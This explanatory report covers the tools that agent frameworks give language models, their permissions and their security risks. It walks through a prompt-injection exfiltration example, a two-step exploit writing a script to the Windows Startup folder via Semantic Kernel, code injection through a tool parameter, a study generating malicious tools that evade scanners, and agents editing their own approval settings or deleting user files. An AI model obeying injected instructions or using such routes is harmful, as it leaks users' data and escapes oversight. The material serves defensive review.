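# Tools given to AI agents: files, shells, cloud accounts, credentials and messages, and the security risks they create

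## How an agent framework lets a model act

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model carries out a task by acting on computers and online services, for example by opening files, running commands, changing database records or sending mail. A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions it can call, and an agent framework, which is the software that describes the tools to the model, runs the calls the model outputs and returns the results. Every tool runs with somebody's permissions, so the choice of tools determines both what an agent can usefully do and what it could break or leak.

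A capable agent can be built with little code. Ball's *How to Build an Agent* (2025) describes a working code-editing agent as a language model, a loop and enough tokens (the units of text that models process), and shows how to build one in under 400 lines of code. Huntley's *how to build a coding agent* (2025) similarly describes finished products such as Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as code running in a loop. Without tools, an agent is just a chatbot. A tutorial from the web-development company Vercel starts with a model that has no tools and will describe what a project's configuration file probably contains without having opened it. The tutorial then adds one tool, for reading files.

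### One tool call from start to finish

A file-reading tool is a good place to see the whole process. The developer describes it to the model in a few lines of JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the text of a file on disk.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":   { "type": "string",  "description": "File to read, relative or absolute" },
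      "offset": { "type": "integer", "description": "Line number to start from" },
      "limit":  { "type": "integer", "description": "Maximum number of lines to return" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The three parameters come from the read tool in *How to Build a Harness*, a set of course notes on writing a coding agent. The layout follows OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*. Everything under "parameters" is the schema, which specifies the values a call can include, their types, and which ones are required.

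The framework sends this description to the model together with the user's request, say to summarise a budget. With OpenAI's models the description goes into the system message, the standing instructions in the model's context (the text the model works from), so each extra tool takes up room there and adds to the bill. The model then either answers in prose or returns a structured request:

```json
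{ "name": "read_file", "arguments": { "path": "notes/budget.txt", "limit": 200 } }
```

This request is a tool call, and nothing has accessed the file yet. The framework's code parses the request, looks up the function with that name and runs it. The function in the course notes works out the full path, reads the file from disk, adds line numbers and truncates anything too long. The framework adds the resulting text to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which may output another tool call or finish.

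In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, each response from the model has a "stop reason" that determines whether the loop continues. If the stop reason is "tool_use", the developer's program runs the tools and sends the results back to the model. One response can contain several tool calls. Any other stop reason ends the loop, usually because the model has produced its final answer, but sometimes because it has refused or hit a length limit. A developer can also cap the number of rounds. Vercel's tutorial, for example, stops its agent at ten steps.

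The model receives the function's schema and result, but never its code. A tool described as reading one file could therefore also send the file's contents to a remote server, and neither the model nor a person who had read only the description would know.

### Whose permissions a call uses

The model has no permissions of its own, so what it can do through a tool depends on the permissions of the process, user account or token behind that tool. If the framework runs as an ordinary program on somebody's laptop, read_file can open any file that person's account can open. If a tool connects to an online service, the service checks the tool's access token, whose scope defines the operations and resources it permits.

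Where a tool's code runs also matters, and knowing who supplies the tool doesn't reliably show this. Anthropic publishes schemas for a shell tool and a file-editing tool and has trained its model, Claude, to use them, but the commands run wherever the developer's program executes them. Anthropic's web search and code execution tools run on Anthropic's servers.

Small details of the code can widen or narrow what a call can touch. The read tool in the course notes resolves each path against a working directory, but this doesn't confine it to that directory. An absolute path replaces the working directory, and a path that begins with "../" leads out of it. Unless there is some other check, only the user account's permissions limit what the tool can read. An example in OpenAI's guide narrows what a call can touch. The guide advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the program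 already has, and suggests a refund function with no parameters, where the program supplies the order number. OpenAI suggests this to reduce the model's work, but it also keeps the model from refunding the wrong customer's order, since the call has no field for an order number.

### MCP, and three kinds of product

Many tools now come from outside the framework, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI product and a data source. It gave MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A separate program, the MCP server, offers tools to any compatible agent. The agent's software requests the server's list of tools, receives a name, a schema and usually a description for each, and later has the server run the ones the model calls.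 A server on the user's machine normally runs under the user's own account, while a remote one acts with whatever credentials it holds or receives. The MCP specification allows the list to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorization, so an administrator's token can bring up tools that a restricted token does not. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced a major revision in July.

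Who picks the tools depends on the kind of product. A developer using a library for building agents, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK or the one in Vercel's tutorial, writes or imports the tools and can in principle account for each. A finished coding agent such as Claude Code comes with file and shell tools that its maker chose, and users add others through MCP. A personal assistant agent works inside someone's mail, calendar and chat accounts, where much of what it can access belongs to other people.

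An agent's list of tools can be long. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of office-assistant tasks, provides the same 82 tools on six MCP servers for every task. Six of the tools handle the workspace, including one that runs shell commands and one that runs Python. Another 29 are for Gmail, 12 for Slack and 6 for Google Calendar. The remaining 29 are for Jira, a project tracker, and Shopify, an online shop system. The agent's instructions do not specify which services a task needs. OpenAI's guide suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though for accuracy rather than safety.

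### Reach and destructive reach

Those 82 tools, with the permissions they run under, make up the agent's tool exposure. An agent's *reach* is everything it could read, change, delete or send through its tools, whatever its task. Its *destructive reach* is the part of that reach whose effects are impossible, very difficult or very expensive to undo.

An office assistant with the benchmark's tools might be asked to summarise one document, but its reach includes every message in the mailbox, every Slack channel the account can see, and everything the shell can access. Its destructive reach includes deleting files that have no backup. It also includes sending mail, because nobody can reliably recall a message once a stranger has it, even though the sender loses no data. An agent with only read_file has almost no destructive reach, but its reach could be enormous on a machine full of client records.

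Tool names are a weak guide to what an agent can access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies login details, or through a code execution tool if the user supplies access tokens. Removing only the Drive tool would do little to limit that access if the other two tools kept their credentials.

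### Two ways damage starts

A model can cause damage by mistake, such as when it misreads the request, picks the wrong file, or takes a drastic step that nobody asked for. Stein treats errors and misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its user wants) as separate causes. That distinction is valid for other purposes, but the framework runs a well-formed call in either case. According to Stein, mistakes by agents in live use have deleted production databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and they could do so because the agents had tools for irreversible actions.

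The other method of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose that notes/budget.txt, the file from the earlier example, came from an outside supplier and contains a line telling the model to find the latest contracts and mail them to a certain address. The read tool returns that line along with the figures, and the framework puts it into the same context as the user's request. Models cannot reliably separate text they should obey from text they should only process. If the model follows the line and the agent has a mail tool, the agent sends private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration, and the attacker never has to log in to anything. Injected text can also reach the context through web pages, incoming messages, and tool descriptions written by the operator of a hostile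 MCP server.

According to Stein, access to the open web or other general-purpose tools makes an agent more likely to encounter a planted instruction, but the agent can follow that instruction only if it has a tool for taking action. Criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

An agent's tools can cause the same harm whether the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. A mail tool may send the wrong attachment because the model confused two clients or followed instructions on a stranger's web page, and the mail server cannot distinguish the two cases. A more careful model makes fewer mistakes, and a filter on incoming text may catch some injected instructions. Removing the mail tool, or restricting its access token to saving drafts, limits the harm from both. Some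 frameworks also hold certain calls until a person approves them.

### How many tools there are, and what the counts miss

Stein's study, which gives the best picture so far of what developers have built, covers 177,436 tools published on 19,388 public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, meaning that they change something outside the agent. Human validators agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Only 36% of the published tools act, but when weighted by downloads, their share rose from 27% to 65% over the period, largely because of tools for controlling browsers and whole computers.

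*How are AI Agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute blog post on the same study, gives the starting share as 24% in a chart caption. Both documents give the end point as 65%, and neither explains why the starting figures differ. Several of the post's other figures also differ slightly from the paper's, and some stop a month earlier, so the post may use an earlier version of the data.

The 65% figure is based on downloads, which record installations but don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and he credited each installation to every tool on the server. A browser server with twenty action tools therefore counts twenty times per installation, even if the agent only ever uses one of them. The trend is probably real, given how far it moved, but it describes what developers install, mostly to try out. It leaves out remote servers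 that need no download and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots.

Later counts are much larger. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, found 696,291 tools on 123,069 public MCP servers listed in seven directories in May 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found nearly the same number of servers across 17 marketplaces, 124,267, but 1,328,233 tools. Method probably explains much of the difference. Cohere counted the tools named in the listings, while Tang and colleagues extracted them from the servers' source code because marketplaces rarely list them all. Someone deciding whether to install a server therefore has reason to distrust its listing.

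The studies also categorize the tools' uses differently, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. Stein put 67% of the tools under software and IT work, a category that covers the design and upkeep of any IT system and includes search tools. Tang and colleagues found that 85% serve domains other than software development.

Many of the servers in such counts do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange, and 37.5% never started. Internet scans also give smaller numbers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP-related addresses online in May 2026, but its own scans confirmed about 640 active servers in July.

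Public counts of tools omit private ones. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) leaves out corporate and invite-only registries because no public interface reveals them. Cohere suspects that the servers companies build for their own systems are more often used for back-office work. An agent with access to payroll or customer records may well depend on tools that no survey has counted. A public listing also cannot show which account or token a company will use with a tool, and this information is needed to work out what the agent can access.

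## Listing the tools an agent really has

Working out what an agent can access starts with a complete list of its tools. The most reliable list is the one the framework sends to the model. The framework's documentation covers the tools it ships with, and the agent's source code shows the tools a developer added, but either can omit tools the model can call because many frameworks assemble the final list only when the agent runs.

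### What the frameworks ship

Documentation is still worth reading first, because it names the tools to look for and shows which ones an agent gets without the developer asking for them. Strands Agents, an open-source library from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two rows in the table below because it is retiring its older community package. The row for the newer tools comes from Strands Agents' *Migrate from the community tools package*. OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit, a library for programmers) also has two rows, one for the ordinary agent in OpenAI's *Tools* and one for the newer kind in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*. The Claude Code row comes from Anthropic's *Tools reference*. The CrewAI row covers only the three tools in CrewAI's *E2B Sandbox Tools*, which are part of a larger package. The last row covers a single plug-in for Semantic Kernel, an open-source framework from Microsoft.

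The dates are those of the documentation. A dash means there is no dedicated tool, though a shell can often do the same job.

| Framework and date | Files | Shell or code | Cloud | Credentials or environment | Messages and web | Where the tools run | Default or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands community package (Aug 2026) | `file_read`, `file_write`, `editor` | `shell`, `python_repl`, `code_interpreter`, `cron`, `use_computer` | `use_aws` | `environment` | `slack`, `http_request`, `browser` | Mostly the host; `code_interpreter` in an isolated session | Added |
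| Strands replacements (Nov 2026) | `read`, `write`, `edit` | `shell`, `python_repl` | AWS MCP Server | `shell`, by running `env` | Slack MCP server, `http_request`, `web_fetch` | The agent's sandbox if it has one, otherwise the host; the AWS server is remote | Added |
| OpenAI `Agent` (Apr 2026) | `ApplyPatchTool`, file search | `ShellTool`, `ComputerTool`, code interpreter | — | Secrets for named domains, in the hosted shell | Web search, hosted MCP | OpenAI's servers for hosted tools, the developer's environment for local ones | Added |
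| OpenAI `SandboxAgent` (Jun 2026, beta) | `apply_patch`, `view_image` | Shell | Storage mounts such as Amazon S3 | Environment variables the developer sets | — | A sandbox: local Unix, Docker or a hosted provider | File and shell tools by default; mounts added |
| Claude Code (Sep–Oct 2026) | `Read`, `Edit`, `Write`, `NotebookEdit` | `Bash`, `PowerShell`, `Monitor` | — | — | `WebFetch`, `WebSearch`, `SendMessage`, `PushNotification`, `Artifact` | Wherever Claude Code runs; some deliveries go through Anthropic's servers | Mostly default |
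| CrewAI's E2B tools (undated) | `E2BFileTool` | `E2BExecTool`, `E2BPythonTool` | — | — | — | Virtual machines hosted by the company E2B | Added |
| Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` (2026) | Upload and download helpers | Python | — | — | — | Python in an Azure sandbox, the helpers on the host | Added |

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers build on Claude Code's tools in their own programs and use options to choose among the tools. Microsoft introduced Agent Framework, a successor to Semantic Kernel, in October 2025.

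In their releases from late 2025 and early 2026, LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit both give an agent no tools by default. LangChain has optional tools for files, shell commands, Gmail and Slack. Google's kit has optional tools for web search and for BigQuery, its data warehouse, plus several code executors. One of these executors, `UnsafeLocalCodeExecutor`, runs code inside the agent's own process. Newer releases of both frameworks will probably differ.

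OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, came with far more tools. It had `read`, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` for files, `exec` and `process` for commands, `browser` for the web, `message` for sending messages through the user's chat accounts, `cron` for scheduling, `gateway` for managing OpenClaw itself, and `sessions_spawn` for starting sub-agents. Commands ran on the host unless the user had turned on a sandbox.

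### How the defaults have changed

The first popular agents already had broad tools. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, let GPT-4 read, write and delete files and run Python scripts. It could run shell commands only if the user enabled them, and it waited for approval before each action unless the user chose its "continuous mode". At that time, a developer using LangChain could give a model a Python interpreter or a terminal by adding one word to a list. LangChain moved its Python interpreter and some other code-running parts into a separate experimental package in mid-2023, after researchers found ways to run code through them with injected prompts.

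OpenAI has since moved toward giving agents tools by default, citing isolation as the justification. Its ordinary `Agent` has no tools until a developer adds some, but its `SandboxAgent` can run shell commands and edit files by default. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) introduced the `SandboxAgent` in April, on the principle that developers should expect prompt injection and exfiltration attempts and keep credentials away from where model-written code runs.

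The example in OpenAI's announcement shows how easy it is to overlook an agent's default tools. It defines a "Dataroom Analyst" that compares two years of revenue using only the files in one folder. The code doesn't list any tools, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the agent can only read. Under the defaults that OpenAI documented in June, it also has a shell and a tool for changing files. A developer can replace the default capabilities with a shorter list. OpenAI's example of a shorter list, for an agent that summarises contract renewals, contains only the shell, which can still change files.

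The protection isolation provides depends on which sandbox the developer picked. The announcement's example uses the "Unix-local" sandbox, which creates a temporary workspace on the developer's own machine.

### What Strands now recommends

In the Strands Agents community package, tools that changed files, ran commands or executed code asked the user for confirmation by default. The migration guide covers 48 of those tools, and the replacements for editing files, running commands and executing Python have no confirmation prompt. A developer who wants one has to write a hook, which is a piece of code that runs before each tool call. The replacements run on the host unless a sandbox is configured.

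Some replacements narrow what the agent can access. The old `slack` tool could call every method in Slack's API and used long-lived tokens, while Slack's own MCP server has a selected set of tools and a standard login. The old `mcp_client` let the model connect to servers of its own choosing by supplying a command or web address. The new router connects only to servers the developer has named. Strands Agents dropped `load_tool`, which let the model load files as new tools, without replacing it because developers rarely want that. It has no replacement for `use_computer` either.

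Other replacements can do much more than the tools they replace. The old calculator checked each expression against a list of permitted operations. Strands Agents now suggests using `shell` to run a Python maths library, and warns that `shell` runs whatever it receives. `shell` also replaces `environment`, which protected certain variables and masked secrets, and `cron`. A developer who follows the guide could therefore replace a calculator with a tool that can run any command on the machine. Replacing `use_aws` with the AWS MCP Server hardly changes the set of possible operations, because the server covers the same services. Its AWS permissions or a read-only flag limit what it can do, and there is no confirmation prompt.

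### Why the source code is an incomplete list

A single line of code that connects an MCP server gives the agent every tool the server offers, unless the developer filters them. The set of tools can also change later. In Strands, the new router also hides the tools' names, because the model calls every remote tool through one function, `call_tool`.

An agent can gain tools while it is running. Claude Code has a `ToolSearch` tool that finds and loads other tools when the model needs them, so the first request to the model may leave out tools that a later one includes. A Strands developer can set an agent to load tools from a folder named `tools` and reload them when they change. If the agent also has a `write` tool that can reach the folder, the model could in principle give itself new tools. Configuring a sandbox in Strands can also register the sandbox's own tools without the developer listing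 them.

An agent's tools can also depend on the operating system and on which other tools have been removed. On Windows, Claude Code has `Glob` and `Grep`, two tools for searching files. On macOS and Linux it searches through `Bash` instead, but `Glob` and `Grep` return if a rule removes `Bash`. OpenAI's SDK also lets a developer hide tools from the model according to the user's permissions or the environment, so a list taken from one test account may be incomplete.

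Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a task, are easier to overlook. In Strands, a sub-agent inherits the parent's model and tools by default. In Claude Code, it gets every tool available to sub-agents unless its definition restricts them. Claude Code still checks each of the sub-agent's calls against the user's permission rules, but the parent receives only the final result, not the calls. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can wrap an agent as one tool. The experimental `codex` tool is also a single entry in the outer agent's list, but it runs a coding agent from OpenAI that has its own shell commands, file edits and MCP tools.

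Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular job. Claude Code runs skills through its existing `Skill` tool, so comparing tool names before and after adding a skill would show no change, even if the skill tells the model to upload files somewhere. OpenAI's example loads skills from the main branch of a code repository, so anyone who can change that branch can change what the agent does on its next fresh run.

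### A helper function exposed by accident

A framework's developers can also accidentally expose a function to the model. Microsoft found such a flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

The `SessionsPythonPlugin` lets an agent run Python code in an isolated sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, with its own file system. Code in the sandbox can't access the host, the computer where the agent's own process runs. The plug-in also has helper functions for uploading files to the sandbox and downloading files from it, which have to run on the host. In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, had the label `[KernelFunction]` by mistake. The framework advertises every function with that label to the model, along with its schema.

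One of the helper's parameters, `localFilePath`, sets where on the host the file goes. The model could now choose that path, and nothing checked it. An attacker who could get text in front of the model needed only two instructions:

1. Use the plug-in's code tool to create a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it is harmless.
2. Use the download helper to save the script in the host's Windows Startup folder.

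Windows runs whatever is in the user's Startup folder the next time the user signs in, so an attacker's script placed there would run with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox. This was possible because one of the agent's tools could write files outside the sandbox, not because the sandbox had a defect.

In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload helper accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox, where model-written code could read them.

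Microsoft removed the label, so the download helper is no longer offered to the model as a tool. For developers who call the function from their own code, it also added a check that resolves the path to its full form and accepts it only inside permitted directories. The similar protection for uploads is opt-in, so uploads may remain unrestricted after an upgrade.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, made the flaw public on 6 February and lists version 1.71.0 of the .NET kit as the fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an advisory for Python users, rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 and lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, although its title mentions only .NET. The upload problem may explain the overlap. According to a US government assessment from 9 February in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592*, exploiting the flaw would give an attacker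 total control, but no attacks were known at that time.

A developer who added the plug-in to run Python safely had little reason to read its helpers' source code. But the list of tools sent to the model would have included a download function with a parameter for a path on the host, and a reviewer could have spotted the function there without knowing about the label.

Microsoft's second finding, CVE-2026-26030, would have been much harder to spot that way. Its researchers built a hotel finder with one tool, `search_hotels`, which took the name of a city. Nothing in the tool's schema showed that it could run code, but Semantic Kernel's default filter pasted the city into a line of Python and executed it. An attacker could write a city name that closed the quotation mark and ran any command on the host. The framework checked for dangerous names first, but the researchers found names missing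 from its list and got past the check. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the vulnerability.

### Third-party tools are programs

Both flaws in Semantic Kernel were mistakes, but a stranger who publishes a tool can put harmful code in it on purpose. The code runs as soon as the model makes an ordinary call to the tool, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily an attacker could produce such tools and whether scanners would catch them.

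A locally installed tool normally has the agent's access to the file system, so it can read the agent's stored memory, its documents and any credentials in nearby files. It usually can't see the user's prompt or earlier tool calls unless the model passes them in as parameters. Based on this access, the researchers defined 13 malicious behaviours. Some steal data or credentials. Others delete or corrupt data, or download an attacker's program. The rest use up the processor, stall the agent or encrypt its files.

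Their system prompts a coding model to write a tool with one of these behaviours. An automatic checker then runs the tool in a controlled environment and looks for the behaviour's effect, such as a stolen file arriving at a test server. The checker also compares the structure of the code with earlier tools for the same behaviour and rejects any with a similarity score above 0.7, so that catching one tool doesn't make it easy to catch the rest. If the checker rejects a tool, the model receives feedback and tries again until one is accepted.

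This worked for every behaviour and model tested. Without the checker, success was erratic, and one small model produced a working processor-hijacking tool only 2% of the time. Safety training made little difference. Commercial and open models that had it needed about 2.9 attempts on average, compared with about 2.5 for models with that training weakened or removed. A working malicious tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 US cents to produce on the commercial models.

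Hu and colleagues made 1,300 standalone malicious tools in this way. They also collected 10,573 real Python tools from three public marketplaces and inserted malicious code into 5,727 of them, where it would run every time a model called the tool. They ran 130 of these altered tools by hand. All 130 did the harm while still doing their advertised job, so a user who installed one and tried it out would see it working.

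The scanners did badly. VirusTotal, which combines many commercial antivirus products, missed all of the standalone tools and nearly all of the altered ones. Cisco's scanner for MCP servers raised almost no false alarms and caught most of the altered tools that sent data to an outside server, but it missed 90% of those that harvested credentials and every one that planted false records in the agent's memory. Flagging a tool if any of six scanners flagged it reduced the misses on altered tools to roughly 8%, but it also raised false alarms on about two-thirds of the harmless repositories, which is too many for most people to investigate.

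Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.4% for this combined scanner, which overstates how well it works. About 86% of the test samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher.

The tools were synthetic, so the study can't show how common malicious tools are in real marketplaces, but it does show that they are easy to make and that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. Installing a third-party tool calls for the same caution as running an unknown program under the agent's account, which includes checking who publishes it, reading its code where possible (88% of the real tools in the collection had fewer than 100 lines) and pinning it to one version. A tool that runs only on its supplier's servers can't read local files in this way, but it receives everything the model sends it, and nobody outside the supplier can inspect its code.

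### Taking the inventory

The first step is to save what the framework actually sends to the model. OpenAI's documentation has a short loop that prints each tool's name, description and schema, but the loop covers only tools made from ordinary functions. It would skip `ShellTool` and `ApplyPatchTool`, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to see. Saving the whole request, through the framework's logs or a proxy between the agent and the model's provider, avoids the problem. For interfaces that put the tools in a top-level list, this script prints one line per tool:

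```python
import hashlib, json, sys

request = json.load(open(sys.argv[1]))   # one saved request to the model
for tool in request["tools"]:
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    label = tool.get("name") or tool["type"]
    print(label, hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()[:12])
```

The code after each name is a fingerprint of the tool's entire entry. It changes if anyone edits the description or adds a parameter, even when the name stays the same.

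One request rarely shows every tool, so the reviewer needs one from each operating system and user role in use, one from each sub-agent, and some from late in a long task, after the framework has loaded any deferred tools. If one entry stands for many tools, as with Strands' router or OpenAI's `codex`, the inventory must also list those tools. The reviewer must list installed skills separately.

The second step is to record where each tool comes from and whose permissions it uses. Three Strands tools might look like this in an inventory:

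| Tool | Supplier and version | Where it runs | Permissions | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `write` | Strands, version fixed by the developer | Host, because no sandbox is configured | The account running the agent | Create or overwrite any file that account can write |
| `aws___call_aws` | AWS MCP Server, which AWS runs and updates | AWS's servers | The AWS role behind the connection | Anything the role permits, including deletion |
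| `subagent` | Strands, version fixed by the developer | Same as the parent agent | Same as the parent agent | Everything the parent's tools can do |

The permissions in the list have to be taken from the system that enforces them, such as the operating system's account settings or the cloud provider's console, because a tool's description doesn't limit what the tool can do. An example in the Strands Agents documentation makes a supposedly stricter shell by giving the standard one a new name and a new description: "Run read-only shell commands. Do not modify files." The description is only an instruction to the model, and the shell can still modify files.

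The third step is to repeat the capture at every release and compare it with the last one, because products change quickly. *Claude Code Tools* (2025), a blog post, lists 18 tools captured from Claude Code on 9 December 2025. Anthropic's reference listed more than 40 in September 2026. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since no single session has every tool in the reference, but the additions include tools for scheduling tasks, publishing web pages and messaging other agents. Within a month, Anthropic had added an entry for `SubagentHandback`, a tool that a sub-agent receives in some conditions even if the sub-agent's definition forbids it.

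The list can also change between releases of the agent. The sample code in Strands' migration guide starts an MCP server with the version set to "latest", so a restart alone can bring in new code. Setting a specific version prevents this for software the developer installs. Operators of remote servers can update them at any time, so the comparison also has to run on a schedule.

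## File tools: reading, overwriting and deleting

A file tool that accepts any path, such as Strands' `write` in the sample inventory, can reach any file its user account can. On an ordinary laptop, that includes the user's documents, photos, mail archive, synced cloud folders and program settings, as well as the project the agent is meant to work on.

Some products add their own rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the built-in file tools of six coding agents. Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot blocked access to paths outside the project, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user first, and Cursor allowed it. Codex CLI asked before reading outside the project and blocked writes there.

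Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US vulnerability database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. In 158 reports somebody suffered actual harm, and another 49 demonstrated an attack. Across these 207 reports, 44% of the harm came from writes, 39% from deletions and 17% from leaked secrets. The collection is useful for seeing what kinds of damage occur, but it can't show how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to post about damage than about uneventful use.

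### Reading, overwriting and deleting

Letting an agent read any file is risky even though reading changes nothing on the disk, because the contents also go to whoever runs the model, and a backup can't reverse a leak. Search tools also read files, and a single call can cover a whole disk. In one report, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory. Such a search may also turn up passwords and keys.

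A write tool can destroy as much as a delete tool, so an agent with `read` and `write` but no `delete` can still do a lot of damage. In the reports, some agents replaced source files with placeholders or cut them to zero bytes. The filename remains, so the loss can be harder to notice than a deletion. Moving a file can also destroy another one if the destination name is already taken. A tool that can only create new files, and returns an error if the name exists, is much safer.

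On Linux and macOS, making a file read-only often doesn't prevent its deletion, because permission to delete a file normally comes from the folder that holds it. Command-line deletions also usually skip the Recycle Bin or Trash. A file tool can instead offer soft delete, which moves files to a holding folder so that someone can restore them for a set period. The agent must not have permission to empty that folder.

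### Files that run later

Writing a file can amount to running a program if something else later runs or obeys the file. The download helper in Semantic Kernel (CVE-2026-25592) was dangerous for this reason, because it could write to the Windows Startup folder. Many ordinary files have the same property:

| File the agent can write | What uses it later | Whose permissions apply then |
|---|---|---|
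| Start-up folder, or a terminal's start-up file | The operating system or terminal, at the next sign-in or session | The user's |
| Build script, test set-up or package install script | The next build, test run or installation | The developer's, or the build server's |
| Editor settings stored with a project | The editor, when someone opens the project | The user's |
| The agent's own settings, instructions, skills or list of MCP servers | The agent, often at its next start | The agent's, possibly with fewer checks |

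An agent can also affect other machines by editing build scripts. An agent with no cloud access might edit a script that later runs on a company server with permission to release software. An inventory of the agent's own tools and accounts wouldn't include that server, so the reviewer also has to check how the files the agent changed are used after it finishes.

The agent's own settings need particular care because they may determine which calls require a person's approval. An agent that can edit them could remove that requirement, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Confining writes to the project folder doesn't solve this, because projects often contain settings files and nearly always contain code that somebody will run. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allowed all writes inside the project, and they cite three reports of agents using such access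 to change the editor's security settings.

One sensible design is to make the settings and instruction files read-only for the agent, preferably by having another account own both the files and their folder. Build scripts are harder to protect because coding agents often need to change them. Either a person has to read each change before anything runs it, or the build has to run in a sandbox without valuable credentials.

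### Restricting paths

A path restriction limits a file tool to a list of allowed folders. The tool should first resolve the requested path to its canonical form, the full path with every ".." removed and every link followed, and then compare it with the allowed folders.

Suppose the only allowed folder is `/home/ana/project`, and the model requests this file:

`/home/ana/project/../tax/2025.pdf`

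The text begins with the allowed folder, so a check on the raw text would accept the path. But the ".." leads out of that folder, to `/home/ana/tax/2025.pdf`. Rejecting every path that contains ".." would catch this case but not a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file or folder. If `/home/ana/project/data` is a link to `/home/ana/clients`, then `/home/ana/project/data/list.csv` appears to be inside the project but leads to a client list outside it. The text of the path doesn't show this, so the code has to use the filesystem to find out where the path leads.

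In Python, a basic check needs only a few lines:

```python
from pathlib import Path

ALLOWED = [Path("/home/ana/project").resolve()]

def checked(path):
    real = Path(path).resolve()        # removes ".." and follows links
    if not any(real.is_relative_to(folder) for folder in ALLOWED):
        raise PermissionError(f"outside the allowed folders: {real}")
    return real                        # open this path, not the original text
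```

`is_relative_to` compares whole folder names. A plain test of whether one piece of text begins with another would also accept `/home/ana/project-old`, a different folder.

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, a widely copied example of a file server for agents, contained that mistake. The security company Cymulate disclosed it in mid-2025 as CVE-2025-53110, along with CVE-2025-53109, a flaw in how the server handled links. The server resolved links and detected when one led outside the allowed folders, but its error handling then checked the folder that contained the link. Because that folder was allowed, the request went through. Cymulate showed that an attacker could use this flaw to write a file that macOS runs at login. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1.

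Even after a correct check, another program, including the agent's own shell, could replace a folder with a link before the file is opened. A hard link, which gives the same file a second name, can also get past the check because it has no separate target to resolve. Operating-system controls that apply when the file is opened are stronger, because every program has to go through them.

More seriously, the check only covers the tool that contains it. In 77 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the shell bypassed rules on the file tools, for example by printing a file that the read tool had blocked. A path restriction on `read_file` is worth having if the agent has no shell, but if it has one, the same restriction has to apply to the shell's process too.

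### Three reported deletions

The best-known file losses of the past 15 months needed no attacker. Each began with a routine piece of tidying on a Windows computer.

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, and asked it to reorganise some files. The agent issued a command to create a new folder, which probably failed, and then moved the files as if the folder existed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Windows treated the missing folder's name as a new filename, so each file took that name and replaced the one before it, until only the last remained. An attempt to reverse the moves failed.

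The model's final message in that session gave security limits as the reason it could not search outside the project directory, which was by then empty. The move commands had apparently sent the files outside that directory despite those limits, which then kept the agent from looking for them. Checking that the folder existed before the first move, or using a move command that refused to overwrite, would have prevented the loss.

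The evidence for this case comes from Gupta himself. AI Incident Database links to his GitHub report and to what he presents as the full session log, which most such posts don't include. His explanation of the cause is less certain. In a caveat quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, he says he has "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and wrote the analysis with AI help.

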